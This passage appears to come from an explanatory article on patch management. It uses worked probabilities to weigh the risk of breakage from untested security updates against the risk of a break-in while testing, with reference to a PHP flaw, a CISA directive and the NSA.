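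The people who install patches now have more work to do. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. If, for illustration, each fix had a one in 10,000 chance of breaking something on a given system, the chance of at least one breakage would be 1.7% with 170 fixes and 13% with 1,400. No single system needs all 1,400, because they cover many products, but the risk grows in the same way for a company that runs most of those products.

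Whether to skip testing depends on how likely an attack is in the meantime. Suppose that a week of tests would cut the chance of an outage from 2% to 0.5%, and that a break-in costs 20 times as much as an outage. Waiting is then better only if the chance of a break-in during that week is below 0.075%. In late October, the risk for a public website with the PHP flaw was well above that. The risk for a classified network that outsiders can't reach was probably below it, unless an intruder was already inside. CISA's directive also distinguishes between exposed systems and others, but it doesn't apply to national security systems, so its three-day limit was not the reason the NSA hurried.
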